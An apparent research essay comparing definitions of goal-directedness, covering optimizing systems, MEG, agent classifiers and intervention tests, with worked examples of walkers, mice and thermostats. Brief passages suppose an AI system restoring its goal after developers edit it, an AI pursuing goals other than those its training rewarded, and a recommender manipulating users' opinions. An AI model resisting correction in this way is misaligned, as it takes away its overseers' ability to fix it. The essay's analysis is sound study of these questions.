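John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that some optimisation happens without any gradual approach to a target. A program could find the lowest point of (*x* − 3)² by setting the slope, 2(*x* − 3), to zero and solving to get *x* = 3. It never has an estimate to improve. If someone changed a line of the working, the program would probably give the wrong answer, so it isn't an optimizing system by Flint's definition. Wentworth thinks it clearly optimises, and points out that the problem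 of finding a function's highest or lowest value can be stated without mentioning time.

Flint's definition requires a system to recover from perturbations. This computer doesn't, so it isn't an optimizing system, even though it passes through a series of states before it prints the answer.

Wentworth is right about optimisation in the mathematical sense. Excluding the solver still seems correct for goal-directedness, because it does nothing if someone erases its answer. A larger system that contains the solver may still be goal-directed. For example, a navigation device might calculate each route in one go, with no way to correct a mistake. If it calculates a new route whenever the driver misses a turn, the car will still reach its destination from many different streets.

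Wentworth also describes a case where this matters for AI. A system might use gradual optimisation to solve small parts of a problem, then combine the results in a single step. Making sure that each part had an acceptable target would not show that the whole system had one.

### Replacing the target set with an ordering

A state is either in the target set or outside it, but many goals can be met to different degrees. Flint notes that a person who works to make money has no highest bank balance to aim for. If the target set starts at £1 million, £999,999 counts as a failure and £10 million counts the same as £1 million. Kosoy thinks a utility function would be more natural for agents, because it can represent every level of success.

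Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, uses an ordering of states instead of a target set. It calls a system optimizing if its trajectory moves up a given ordering. If one region of the system is responsible for this, that region is an optimizer. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that the ordering need not represent anyone's preferences, since the system may contain no optimizer. Flint's tree, for example, has none.

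Alex Altair, who writes Dovetail's wiki, measures how far up the ordering a state is in bits, much as Yudkowsky does. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls this Altair's *absolute optimisation*. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 heights, and lower heights rank higher in the ordering. A ball just inside the lower half scores 1 bit and a ball at the bottom scores 10, so a ball that rolls from the first position to the second gains 9 bits. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) proposes a counterfactual version of the measure for systems that would move up the ordering anyway.

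Altair acknowledges in a *draft introduction to optimization* that someone could declare whatever trajectory a system followed to be the ordering, which makes it easy to find optimisation everywhere. Even the billiard balls would then be optimising for the arrangement in which they happened to stop. Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* says that this is not a serious threat to definitions that use an ordering, but that a good definition has to explain why.

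Flint's definition is harder to satisfy by fitting a target to one run, because the target set must attract the system from many starting points. Altair says the group's approach differs from Flint's in considering only a single trajectory. One could combine the two by requiring the system to climb the same ordering from many starting states and after perturbations. The billiard balls would fail this test, since the ordering that fits one run wouldn't fit the next.

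An ordering also leaves out how much better one state is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring each outcome's utility relative to the worst one, but adding an imaginary disaster with zero probability could then make the score arbitrarily low. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* points out that an ordering also provides no way to average a system's performance over a trajectory. An analyst has to use something like its worst or median moment instead, and the choice can change the result.

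Altair thinks that optimisation requires only an ordering of states, and that agents need numerical values for them because they choose between risks. Suppose that five states, from worst to best, are A, B, C, D and E. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions are worth 2.4 on average. If E is worth 5 instead, the ordering is the same, but the second action is worth 3 on average and is better than the first. Gradient descent doesn't face such choices, because it only moves downhill. On this account, Flint's square-root program optimises but isn't an agent.

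*A Framework for Objective-Driven Dynamical Stochastic Fields* (2025) restores the division between agent and environment that Flint removed. One entity acts as the agent and another as its environment, which supplies a signal for the agent to minimise. The agent always follows the same rule, and the paper suggests treating its tendency to minimise as innate and the results as learned. This makes room for the learning that Kosoy finds missing from Flint's definition, but it requires deciding in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins.

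## Definitions that check a goal attribution against the mechanism

An observer can predict a system well by attributing a goal to it, or watch it return to a target set, without knowing how it works. Some researchers accept a goal attribution only if the system's causal workings also support it. As in a predictive definition, an observer proposes what the system believes and wants, but whether the proposal is correct depends on the system's own dynamics.

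### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, adapt Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer checks whether attributing a goal to a machine helps predict what it does. They assume that the observer already knows how the machine works inside, which they admit is a strong assumption. The observer instead checks whether the machine's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs without contradiction.

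At each step, the machine produces an output that depends only on its internal state, receives an input and moves to a new state. The observer interprets it with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a decision problem about a world that the decision-maker cannot fully see. The POMDP specifies the world's hidden states, how actions change them, how likely each input is, and what reward each action earns. The observer also assigns a belief to every internal state, meaning a probability for each hidden state. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

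1. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' rule gives.
2. In every state, the machine's output is the best action for the belief assigned to that state.

Suppose a mechanical mouse has two internal states, A and B. The input "left" always puts it in A, and the input "right" always puts it in B. The mouse goes left in A and right in B. An observer proposes that someone hides cheese on the left or the right at random in each round, that the mouse's nose is correct 80% of the time, and that the mouse wants the cheese. The observer interprets A as the mouse being 80% sure that the cheese is on the left, and B as the mouse being 80% sure that it is on the right.

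Before each input, the two positions are equally likely. After the input "left", Bayes' rule gives the left side a probability of

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

which matches the belief assigned to A. Going left in A then finds the cheese 80% of the time, and going right finds it 20% of the time, so the action is right too. The same holds for B. Now suppose that the mouse gets stuck in A and stays there whatever it smells. After the input "right", Bayes' rule requires a belief of 20% for the left side, but the mouse is still in the state that means 80%. The reading fails, and the observer has to find another.

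Biehl and Virgo's own example also has two hidden states, but its machine can be in any state *m* from 0 to 1, which they interpret as the probability of hidden state 1. The machine takes action 1 if *m* is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. At *m* = 0, it takes action 1, which makes the two hidden states equally likely. Input 1 then arrives with probability 0.2 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2. If input 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25, and the machine's formula also moves *m* to 0.25.

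The condition on actions fails for the printed rewards. When the machine is certain of hidden state 1, it takes action 2 for a reward of 0, although action 1 would earn 4 and reduce its later reward by less than 4. The numbers are probably costs, since they come from a 1978 paper by Sondik on minimising costs. If so, the machine chooses the better action when it is certain of either hidden state.

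A consistent belief can still be false, because the POMDP describes the world as the machine supposedly sees it. A mouse that keeps searching an empty corner for cheese can pass this test, although its search scores zero on MEG. But the test requires updating to follow Bayes' rule exactly, so it excludes any animal or neural network that only approximates the rule.

### Why consistency is too weak

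The mechanical mouse has other consistent readings. Suppose its nose is wrong 80% of the time and it wants to avoid cheese. In state A, it then believes the cheese is probably on the right, so it goes left. This reading passes the check as easily as the original one.

McGregor and colleagues show that consistency rules out very little. They describe a system only by its policy. A reading consists of an imagined world and a success event that may happen at any step, and the system can't tell whether it has happened. The reading is permissible if no other policy is more likely to succeed at least once. Every system has a permissible reading, because an observer can always imagine a world where success is impossible and all policies are therefore equally good.

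That reading is trivial because it fits everything. A reading is more informative if it makes the system's policy the only best one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove that such a reading exists for a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic.

A policy that involves chance is a mixture of other policies, just as tossing a coin to choose between left and right is a mixture of always going left and always going right. Its probability of success is an average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well, and the random policy is never the only best one.

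For a deterministic policy, the proof constructs a world where any departure from the policy removes all further chance of success. For example, suppose that each step that follows the policy brings success with probability 1/2, and that no step can bring success after a wrong one. A system that always follows the policy eventually succeeds with probability 1. One that first departs from it on the third step has had only two chances, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. The probability of success must stay below 1 after any finite number of steps, because otherwise the system's later actions would make no difference.

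This construction works for a chess program, but also for a stone that always stays where it is, since the stone behaves exactly like an agent that believes moving would be disastrous. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They think it challenges Orseau and colleagues' classifier, which never considers such interpretations because it allows only four goals and takes the layout of the grid as given. The theorem doesn't refute the classifier, but it does show how much the classifier depends on these restrictions.

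McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework gives no way to tell which of the permissible readings is better, although Dennett thought the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can compute or remember. Such limits can change which policies are optimal under a given reading. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. The only optimal policy without memory is a random one, tossing a coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

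Even an observer who knows a machine's internal states can attribute a goal to almost any machine, because the observer is free to invent both the world and the goal. For any machine whose current state and input determine its next state, the observer can propose that the hidden world is an exact copy of the machine, receiving the same inputs, and that the machine earns a reward whenever its output matches the copy's. The observer then interprets each internal state as certainty that the copy is in the same state. Under this interpretation, the machine's beliefs always follow Bayes' rule and it always takes the best action, so every such machine passes Biehl and Virgo's test.

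### Changing what a system's actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A stone that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not qualify. It stops the water as well as a stone chosen for the job, but it would not grow to fit a wider pipe. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does, and so might mistake the stone for an agent.

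Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square on its left and one on its right. The mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. The experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse ends up where it chose to go only a quarter of the time. Now choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.70. A mouse that learns about the new ice and starts choosing left is an agent. A clockwork mouse that always heads right is not, although before the change the two behaved identically.

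The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the trial many times on the new ice and recording the policy the mouse settles on. Without this requirement, even a very capable agent would fail whenever an experimenter changed something without its knowledge.

Further interventions can identify the goal. Suppose the experimenter gives out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse adapts to changes in the cheese's location even when getting the cheese leads to nothing further, it values the cheese for its own sake.

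This test excludes the stone that supposedly believes moving would ruin everything, since no change to its surroundings makes it act differently. It also excludes a triangle that runs in circles by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. If someone reversed its controls, so that the command for left moved it right, the triangle would still send the same commands and leave the circle. Everything the triangle does is consistent with the goal of sending those commands, but the definition requires a system to respond to the effects of its actions.

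The thermostat does not count as an agent either, because it would behave the same way if its heater cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent, while the finished policy generally is not. They consider this important because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Biehl and Virgo, by contrast, consider only the machine as it is now.

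The verdict is less clear for a finished AI system. A language model with fixed weights can read that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, and stop using the command. One experimenter might describe this as a change of policy, and another as the same policy responding to a new input. A reader commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* argues more generally that nothing clearly separates the variables in a single interaction from the mechanisms that are supposed to stay fixed throughout it. People, for instance, can change their whole policy after one event. The objection is serious for AI agents that take in new information while they work. An experimenter can still test whether such an agent adapts, but must first decide what counts as telling it about the change.

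### What the intervention test depends on

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that decisions and goals are relative to a frame, meaning the experimenter's choice of which variables to include. They give the example of someone who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the procedure identifies the blueprint as a decision and accuracy as its goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it includes the blueprint but leaves out accuracy, the thermometer becomes the goal. All three models are reasonable descriptions of the same events, but labelling the thermometer a decision does not mean that the thermometer is the agent.

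The test can also miss an agent if the intervention is too small. If the mouse ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, choosing right still gets the cheese 58% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to change its policy. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure gives the correct answer only under strong assumptions. For example, every agent must choose optimally after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. A person and a robot that want exactly the same outcome violate another assumption, and the procedure counts them as one agent.

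Even so, thinking through the interventions can expose mistakes. An earlier proposal tried to stop a recommendation system from manipulating its users' opinions by rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions were based on a model of each user's original opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually train such predictors on past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the policy the system learned. By their definition, the system would be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

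### Goals stored inside the system

The intervention test doesn't specify what a goal looks like inside a system, but some researchers want a definition that requires the goal itself to be there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with guidance from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. The essay compares this to honesty, where people who usually tell the truth are honest in their behaviour but are mechanistically honest only if they value truthfulness.

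Two programs might both behave as if they have the goal of solving mazes, one by searching through possible routes until it finds the exit and the other by following good rules of thumb. Only the first has an explicit optimisation process. The essay conjectures that a system that behaves in a goal-directed way will also have a goal and an optimisation process inside it, at least if its goals are complicated enough and its environments diverse enough, because rules of thumb will eventually fail to cover some situations. The essay offers no proof and leaves open how much optimisation such rules could store in advance. *Portia* spiders, which follow a simple visual rule around obstacles to their prey, suggest that it may be quite a lot.

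A commenter on the essay replied that the two maze programs behave the same way only in the mazes that someone has tried, and that if they did so in every possible maze, the difference between their mechanisms would not matter. This is a good reason to examine the mechanisms as evidence about behaviour, which is how Shimi sees them, but it is not a reason to make them part of the definition.

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". Turning a thermostat's dial from 20°C to 15°C changes the temperature at which the room settles, so the dial stores the target. But the thermostat doesn't stabilise that target, because it does nothing to turn the dial back. An AI system that restored its goal after its developers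 had edited it would be much harder to correct. The paper gives this kind of difficulty as one reason for trying to locate and control goal representations.

### Many mechanisms, and goals partly outside the system

Rajcic and Søgaard have two objections to looking for goals inside a system. The first is *multiple realisability*, which means that very different mechanisms can produce the same property. Two systems can both pursue cheese but work in completely different ways, and a single system may have several algorithms for pursuing it. An observer who has learned what a goal looks like in one system may therefore fail to recognise it in another. When Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read networks' goals from their raw weights, they did no better than chance.

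Multiple realisability is a good argument against defining a goal by one particular structure, but it doesn't show that a goal has no structure in a given system. An old thermostat stores its target in the position of a metal strip and a new one stores it as a number in memory, and an engineer can find and change the target in either. The objection also doesn't apply to the definition in *Discovering Agents*, which accepts any mechanism that adapts in the right way.

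Evidence from animals also challenges the idea of an explicit goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues' finding that mice encode their progress through a task, and conclude that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it, as long as it tracks its progress. A defender of explicit goals could call this record of progress an indirect representation of the goal, but then the system would no longer separate neatly into a goal and a process that pursues it.

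Rajcic and Søgaard's other objection is a form of *externalism*, the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the mind. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Someone who examined its brain would find "yellow" and nothing about cheese. Similarly, an astronaut may be heading for Venus while thinking of it only as the Evening Star. They conclude that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents, and recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges when several agents interact in a simulation.

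An experimenter could offer the mouse white cheese and yellow wax. If it always chooses the wax, even after learning that wax is inedible, there is little reason to say that it still wants cheese. If it switches to the cheese after trying both, it was using yellow only as a sign of what it wanted. The mouse's brain may represent only "yellow" at the start in both cases, so part of the evidence for its goal lies in how it learns. The mouse's past also matters, because if it was originally rewarded with cheese, then the mouse and its training together were directed at cheese, even if the trained mouse now pursues anything yellow. Similarly, an AI system may pursue something other than what its training rewarded, so developers who know what they rewarded may still not know the system's goal.

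## Whether the two definitions pick out the same systems

Neither definition implies the other. A system can converge on an outcome even if attributing that goal to it doesn't help anyone predict its behavior. A system can also make exactly the choices we would predict by attributing a goal to it, yet rarely reach that goal.

| System | Predictive verdict | Dynamical verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Walker that always heads for a corridor's only exit | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
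| Walker that tosses a coin in the same corridor | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Walker that heads for the exit over a floor that usually collapses | Goal-directed | Not goal-directed |
| Ball in a valley | Not goal-directed, though it can get the maximum MEG score | Weakly goal-directed |
| Go-playing network | Goal-directed | Goal-directed, together with the board and opponent |
| Face recogniser | Borderline, with a high MEG score | Not goal-directed |

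### A random walker in a corridor

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. A walker starts in cell 5 and tosses a coin before every step to choose left or right. The walk ends when it reaches cell 0. If it walks into the wall at the far end of cell 10, it stays in that cell and the step still counts.

The walker eventually reaches cell 0 with probability 1. Ten steps to the left in a row are enough from any cell, and the coin produces them with probability 1/1,024, so every block of ten steps has at least that chance of ending the walk.

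To find the average length of the walk, start at the wall and work out how long the walker takes to get one cell further left. In cell 10, each step has an even chance of leading to cell 9, so this takes 2 steps on average. In cell 9, half of the time the first step leads straight to cell 8. Otherwise the walker is in cell 10 and has to get back to cell 9 before it can try again. If *t*₁₀ and *t*₉ are the average times for getting one cell further left from cells 10 and 9, then

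*t*₉ = 1 + ½(*t*₁₀ + *t*₉), which gives *t*₉ = *t*₁₀ + 2 = 4.

The same reasoning applies to every other cell, so each takes 2 steps longer than the cell on its right. The average is 12 steps for cell 5 and 20 for cell 1. A walker that starts in cell 5 therefore needs

12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 20 = 80 steps.

A directed walker, which always goes left, needs 5.

Both walkers converge on cell 0 from anywhere in the corridor, even if they are moved to a different cell on the way, but their MEG scores are as far apart as possible. Suppose the utility function subtracts one point for each step before the walker arrives. Going left is then the only best choice in every cell, so the directed walker scores the maximum of log 2 per step, or 3.47 over five steps. The random walker scores zero because, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, choosing at random scores zero for every utility function.

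This result depends on the penalty for delay. If utility depended only on whether the walker ever arrived, coin-tossing would be as good as going left. It would also be the least predictable way to guarantee arrival, so the directed walker would score zero too.

### Whether the walker or the corridor converges

Changing the walker and the corridor separately can show where the convergence comes from. A new walker that uses a biased coin and goes right 60% of the time still always ends up in cell 0, after about 726 steps on average. Any walker whose chance of going left is at least some fixed positive number in every cell also always ends up there.

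Now suppose we keep the original coin-tosser but reverse the corridor, so that the exit is at cell 10 and the wall is at cell 0. The coin-tosser always ends up in cell 10, again after 80 steps on average. A walker that always goes left would end up at the wall in cell 0. So the corridor determines where the coin-tosser ends up, whereas the left-going walker's own rule takes it to cell 0 in either corridor.

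The definitions conflict most clearly over the walker with the biased coin. Under the dynamical definition, the walker's target is cell 0, but an observer would predict its steps better by supposing that it slightly prefers the other end.

Tugby describes a similar problem with fragility, taken from the philosopher David Lewis. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it makes a noise when struck, and someone nearby hates the noise so much that he would tear the dish apart. So the dish would break if struck, but because of the man rather than the dish itself. Philosophers in Nagel's tradition hold that a system's goal-directedness comes from its own organisation. By that standard, the coin-tosser does not have the goal of reaching cell 0, just as the dish is not fragile.

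Flint would reject the question, because his definition applies to the walker and the corridor together. In *The ground of optimization*, he compares questions like this to asking whether the fuel pump is what really makes a car move. His position is consistent, but it means that showing the whole system is optimizing does not by itself show anything about the walker. Flint does accept that some systems divide clearly into two parts, and swapping the parts one at a time is a way to check whether a system does.

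### A falling stone and a ball in a valley

Orseau and colleagues say that a falling stone is not an agent, because physics predicts its path better than treating it as an agent does. Physics also better predicts the path of the ball that Flint counts as an optimizing system.

The stone and the ball differ in their dynamics. A stone thrown over flat ground lands in a different place if someone knocks it sideways, so only its height converges, whereas the ball returns to the same point. But the argument about the stone doesn't depend on where it lands, so it applies equally to the ball. Flint calls the ball's optimisation weak because it withstands few kinds of disturbance. For example, if someone turned the ball into a cube, it would stay where it was on the slope.

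Surprisingly, MEG can give the ball the same maximum score of 0.69 as the mouse. Suppose someone releases the ball on the left or right slope at random, and it always rolls towards the bottom. If an observer treats the ball's direction as a decision and the bottom as its goal, the causal model has the same structure as the one for the mouse and the cheese.

A defender of MEG could reply that the ball's direction isn't a decision, since no ball could have rolled uphill. MacDermott and colleagues say that calculating MEG requires being able to run different policies in the environment, which nobody can do with a ball. But their definition lets the observer propose any variable as a decision, so they would have to add a restriction to exclude the ball. The device hypothesis of Orseau and colleagues already excludes the ball.

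### A Go network and a face recogniser

Orseau and colleagues describe AlphaGo's policy network as wanting to win, while Flint says a face-recognition network is not an optimizing system. Both networks turn an input into an output in a single pass, and neither can correct itself if someone changes a number partway through the computation.

The Go network and the face recogniser differ in what happens to their outputs. The Go network's move changes the board, which is its next input once the opponent has replied. Against opponents it can beat, the network wins from many different positions, and it may well still win after someone removes one of its stones. By Flint's definition, the network, the board and such an opponent together form an optimizing system. The face recogniser's answer has no effect on its next input, so if it makes a mistake, nothing in the system corrects it.

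The predictive definition separates the Go network from the face recogniser less clearly. No rule as short as "it wants to win" predicts the Go network's moves without mentioning winning. The face recogniser's outputs can be predicted by the short rule "it wants to name the person correctly", but also by "output the name of the person in the photo", which is short too and mentions no goal. The face recogniser is therefore a borderline case, as the thermostat is for Orseau and colleagues.

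MEG again gives a higher score, because it compares the goal only with chance. MacDermott and colleagues say their causal models cover single decisions such as classifying an image. If the goal is to identify the image correctly, a network that always picks the right name out of 1,000 gets the maximum score of log 1,000, or 6.9. This is ten times the score of the mouse that always finds the cheese, only because the network has more options.

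### Agents that fail

A hazardous environment can stop a system from reaching its goal even if it always makes the best choice. Suppose the corridor's floor is rotten, and each time the walker lands on a cell other than cell 0, there is a 50% chance that the floor gives way and the walk ends. Going left is still the only best choice in every cell, so a walker that always goes left gets the maximum MEG score for the decisions it makes before the walk ends. But it has to survive landing on cells 4, 3, 2 and 1, so it reaches cell 0 in only one of 16 attempts on average, and cell 0 is not its target on the dynamical definition. Its choices still matter a great deal, because a walker that chose each move by tossing a coin would reach cell 0 only about once in 360 attempts.

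The two definitions can also give different results when an agent is incompetent. A chess beginner who plays only grandmasters may choose moves that make sense as poor attempts to win, which is enough for a positive MEG score. But the beginner's games converge on defeat from almost every position.

Under either definition, it is harder to identify the goal of a system that fails in the same way every time. Tugby discusses a bird of prey, invented by the philosopher Douglas Ehring, that regularly misses its aim and only wounds its prey. Its hunts converge on wounded animals, so the dynamical definition implies that it is trying to wound them. An observer who saw the bird follow a wounded animal and strike again could predict its behaviour better by assuming that it wants to kill. But if it always flew away after one strike, assuming that it wants to wound would work at least as well. Tugby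 also suggests a version in which the prey cast unusual shadows that confuse the bird, and there someone could find out what the bird is after by letting it hunt where there are no shadows.

Bedau objects that the dynamical definition assigns the wrong goal to a faulty system, because the system persistently returns to the wrong state. A thermostat whose sensor reads four degrees too low will keep a room at 24°C when the dial is set to 20°C. On the dynamical definition, its goal is 24°C. The predictive definition doesn't settle which goal it has, because attributing to it a desire for 20°C and a mistaken belief about the temperature predicts the same switching as attributing a desire for 24°C and a correct belief. An observer needs other evidence, such as the dial or the designers' plans, to call the thermostat faulty.

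### One system with two different goals

The definitions can also agree that a system has a goal but disagree about what the goal is. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* reports experiments on four kinds of moving pattern from the Lenia simulation. Each pattern started in 360 different directions in ten environments, which contained regions from which the patterns received no information. Three kinds tended to turn away from these regions, and the fourth usually died on reaching them.

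An observer could predict many of the patterns' routes by supposing that they want to avoid places they cannot sense. But their direction of travel doesn't converge on anything. After a disturbance, a surviving pattern returns to its old shape and sets off in a direction that depends on where the disturbance hit it. On the dynamical definition, the goal is therefore to keep its shape, which the paper also describes as apparently the more fundamental goal. The patterns turned sharply only while recovering from severe distortion, when they were close to falling apart. The avoidance is a side effect of how they recover, although knowing about it still helps an observer predict where they will go.

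### When the definitions agree

The two definitions agree on a system if it can reach the goal from every starting state and follows the only optimal policy for getting there. Suppose again that the system loses one point for each step before it arrives. If some policy is sure to reach the goal from every state in a finite average number of steps, the optimal policy is sure to reach it too, because a policy with any chance of never arriving would lose an unlimited number of points on average. The system therefore converges from every state. If someone moves it along the way, it continues from its new state as if it had started there.

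The system also gets the maximum MEG score, because a uniquely optimal policy always does. The observer still has to include starts from every state and check the sign of β to confirm that the system is pursuing the outcome rather than avoiding it.

The directed walker satisfies both parts of the condition. The coin-tosser can reach the goal from anywhere but doesn't follow the best policy. On the rotten floor, the walker follows the best policy, but no policy is sure to reach the goal.

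If several policies are equally good, the definitions can still agree that a system is goal-directed, but the MEG score will be lower. Suppose a walker on an open grid has to reach a square one step east and one step north. A walker that always goes east first arrives just as reliably as if there were only one route. But the goal doesn't predict which route it takes, so the walker scores 2.08 instead of the maximum of 2.77.

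### How each side defends its verdicts

Someone who favours a predictive definition can point out that knowing about the exit doesn't help to predict any of the coin-tosser's steps. It does help to predict where the walk will end, but knowing the corridor's layout and that the walker tosses a coin is enough for that. Almost every policy eventually succeeds in the corridor, so reaching the exit is almost no evidence about the walker. On the rotten floor, the walker's choices are evidence of its goal whether or not the floor holds. People also distinguish trying from succeeding when they judge one another.

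Flint's reasons for his definition are more practical. He wants to pick out systems that could reshape the world, and he says that people care about basins of attraction because they can push the world into one and then leave it alone. This purpose depends on where a system ends up. A guard who has to keep anyone from reaching cell 0 must stop the coin-tosser as well as the directed walker, and can worry much less about a walker on a rotten floor. The ball meets his definition for the same reason. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* suggests keeping such simple systems on the same scale as living things and ranking them all by the complexity of their attractors and basins.

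Flint's argument justifies studying everything that converges, but it doesn't show that the coin-tosser is pursuing cell 0. The guard needs to know that the coin-tosser will arrive, and the corridor's layout is enough to establish that. The predictive definition gives a better answer about what the walker itself is pursuing, because the coin-tosser would behave the same way if the exit were at the other end.

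## How much each verdict depends on the observer's choices

These verdicts depend on which rival explanations the observer considers, which variables they record and how long they watch. Different choices can reverse a verdict even when the system hasn't changed. Both kinds of definition have this problem, although they require different choices.

### Ten moves in a corridor

Suppose the directed walker goes from cell 5 to cell 0, someone puts it back in cell 5, and it repeats the trip. An observer who has seen these ten moves, all to the left, applies the classifier from Orseau and colleagues with two candidate goals, cell 0 and cell 10.

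If the walker's goal is cell 0, all ten moves were correct. A walker that errs with probability ε makes ten correct moves in a row with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the goal is cell 10, all ten moves were mistakes, which has probability ε¹⁰ and also averages 1/11. The goals tie because the classifier assigns equal probability to a walker that always errs and one that never does. The ten moves therefore have probability 1/11 if the walker is an agent.

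The device model keeps a tally of past moves for each *context*, meaning any circumstance that the observer thinks might affect the next move. One observer uses a single context for the whole corridor. After *n* moves to the left, the model gives another one a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the ten moves together have probability

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

This equals the agent's figure, so the probability that the walker is an agent is 0.5.

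Another observer thinks that the walker might behave differently in each cell, and uses a separate context for each. The walker has moved left twice from each of five cells. Each pair of moves has probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, so all ten have probability (1/3)⁵ = 1/243. Now

P(agent) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/243) = 0.96.

Both observers did the arithmetic correctly, but one assumed that the cell makes no difference, and the other assumed that nothing learned in one cell applies to the next. A third observer who gave the two device models equal weight would get 0.66.

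With more data, the first two observers would disagree more. After twenty trips, the single-context device and the agent both have probability 1/101, so the first observer still gives an agent a probability of 0.5. The separate-context device has probability (1/21)⁵, so the second observer's odds in favor of an agent have risen to about 40,000 to 1.

The observer's assumptions about competence determine which goal the walker has, if it has one, without affecting whether it has one. If the observer assumes that the walker errs less than half of the time, the probability that an agent would make these moves is still exactly 1/11, but cell 0 is now 2,047 times more likely than cell 10 to be the goal.

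### Why a universal prior does not settle it

An observer could try to avoid choosing contexts by considering every device that a computer program could describe. Orseau and colleagues explain how to do this, based on work by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Each extra bit in a device's program halves the device's prior weight. If some program predicts the system correctly, the observer's predictions soon become almost as good as that program's.

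However, a program on the list can contain a planner. Suppose that a goal takes *ℓ* bits to write down, and that a program for working out the best way to pursue any goal takes *c* bits. The program "run this planner on this goal" then describes a device in about *ℓ* + *c* bits, and it makes the same predictions as the agent hypothesis. Its weight is smaller only by a factor of 2^*c*. In the notation used for the classifier,

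*D* ≥ 2^−*c* × *A*,

so the odds for an agent can never exceed 2^*c* to 1, however long the observer watches. If the planner takes ten bits, the limit is 1,024 to 1. In a programming language with a built-in planning command that takes only three bits, the limit is 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. The observer chooses the language, and nothing about the walker makes one language the right one.

It seems wrong to count such a program as evidence against a goal, since it has a goal written inside it. But an observer who wanted to remove these programs from the list would need a test of whether a program contains a planner and a goal, and the classifier was supposed to make such a test unnecessary.

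Orseau and colleagues also consider a *speed prior*, which penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. Planning takes time, so a device with a hidden planner gets less weight. The agent hypothesis isn't penalised for its planning time, though, and they warn that everything may then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by giving each goal a weight of 2^−2*ℓ* instead of 2^−*ℓ*, which lowers the weight of a 30-bit goal by a factor of about a billion. They offer this correction as an example and don't derive it.

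### Planners and rewards

Even an observer who knows exactly what a system would do in every situation can't work out its goal from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a *reward function*, which says what it wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, and many pairs produce the same one. All of these pairs make the walker go left in every cell:

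| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | +1 for reaching cell 0, the sooner the better |
| Takes the worst route | −1 for reaching cell 0, the sooner the worse |
| Goes left whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move left |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move left |

The tie between cell 0 and cell 10 was a small example of the same problem, because a walker that has cell 10 as its goal and always errs has an ordinary reward but a strange planner.

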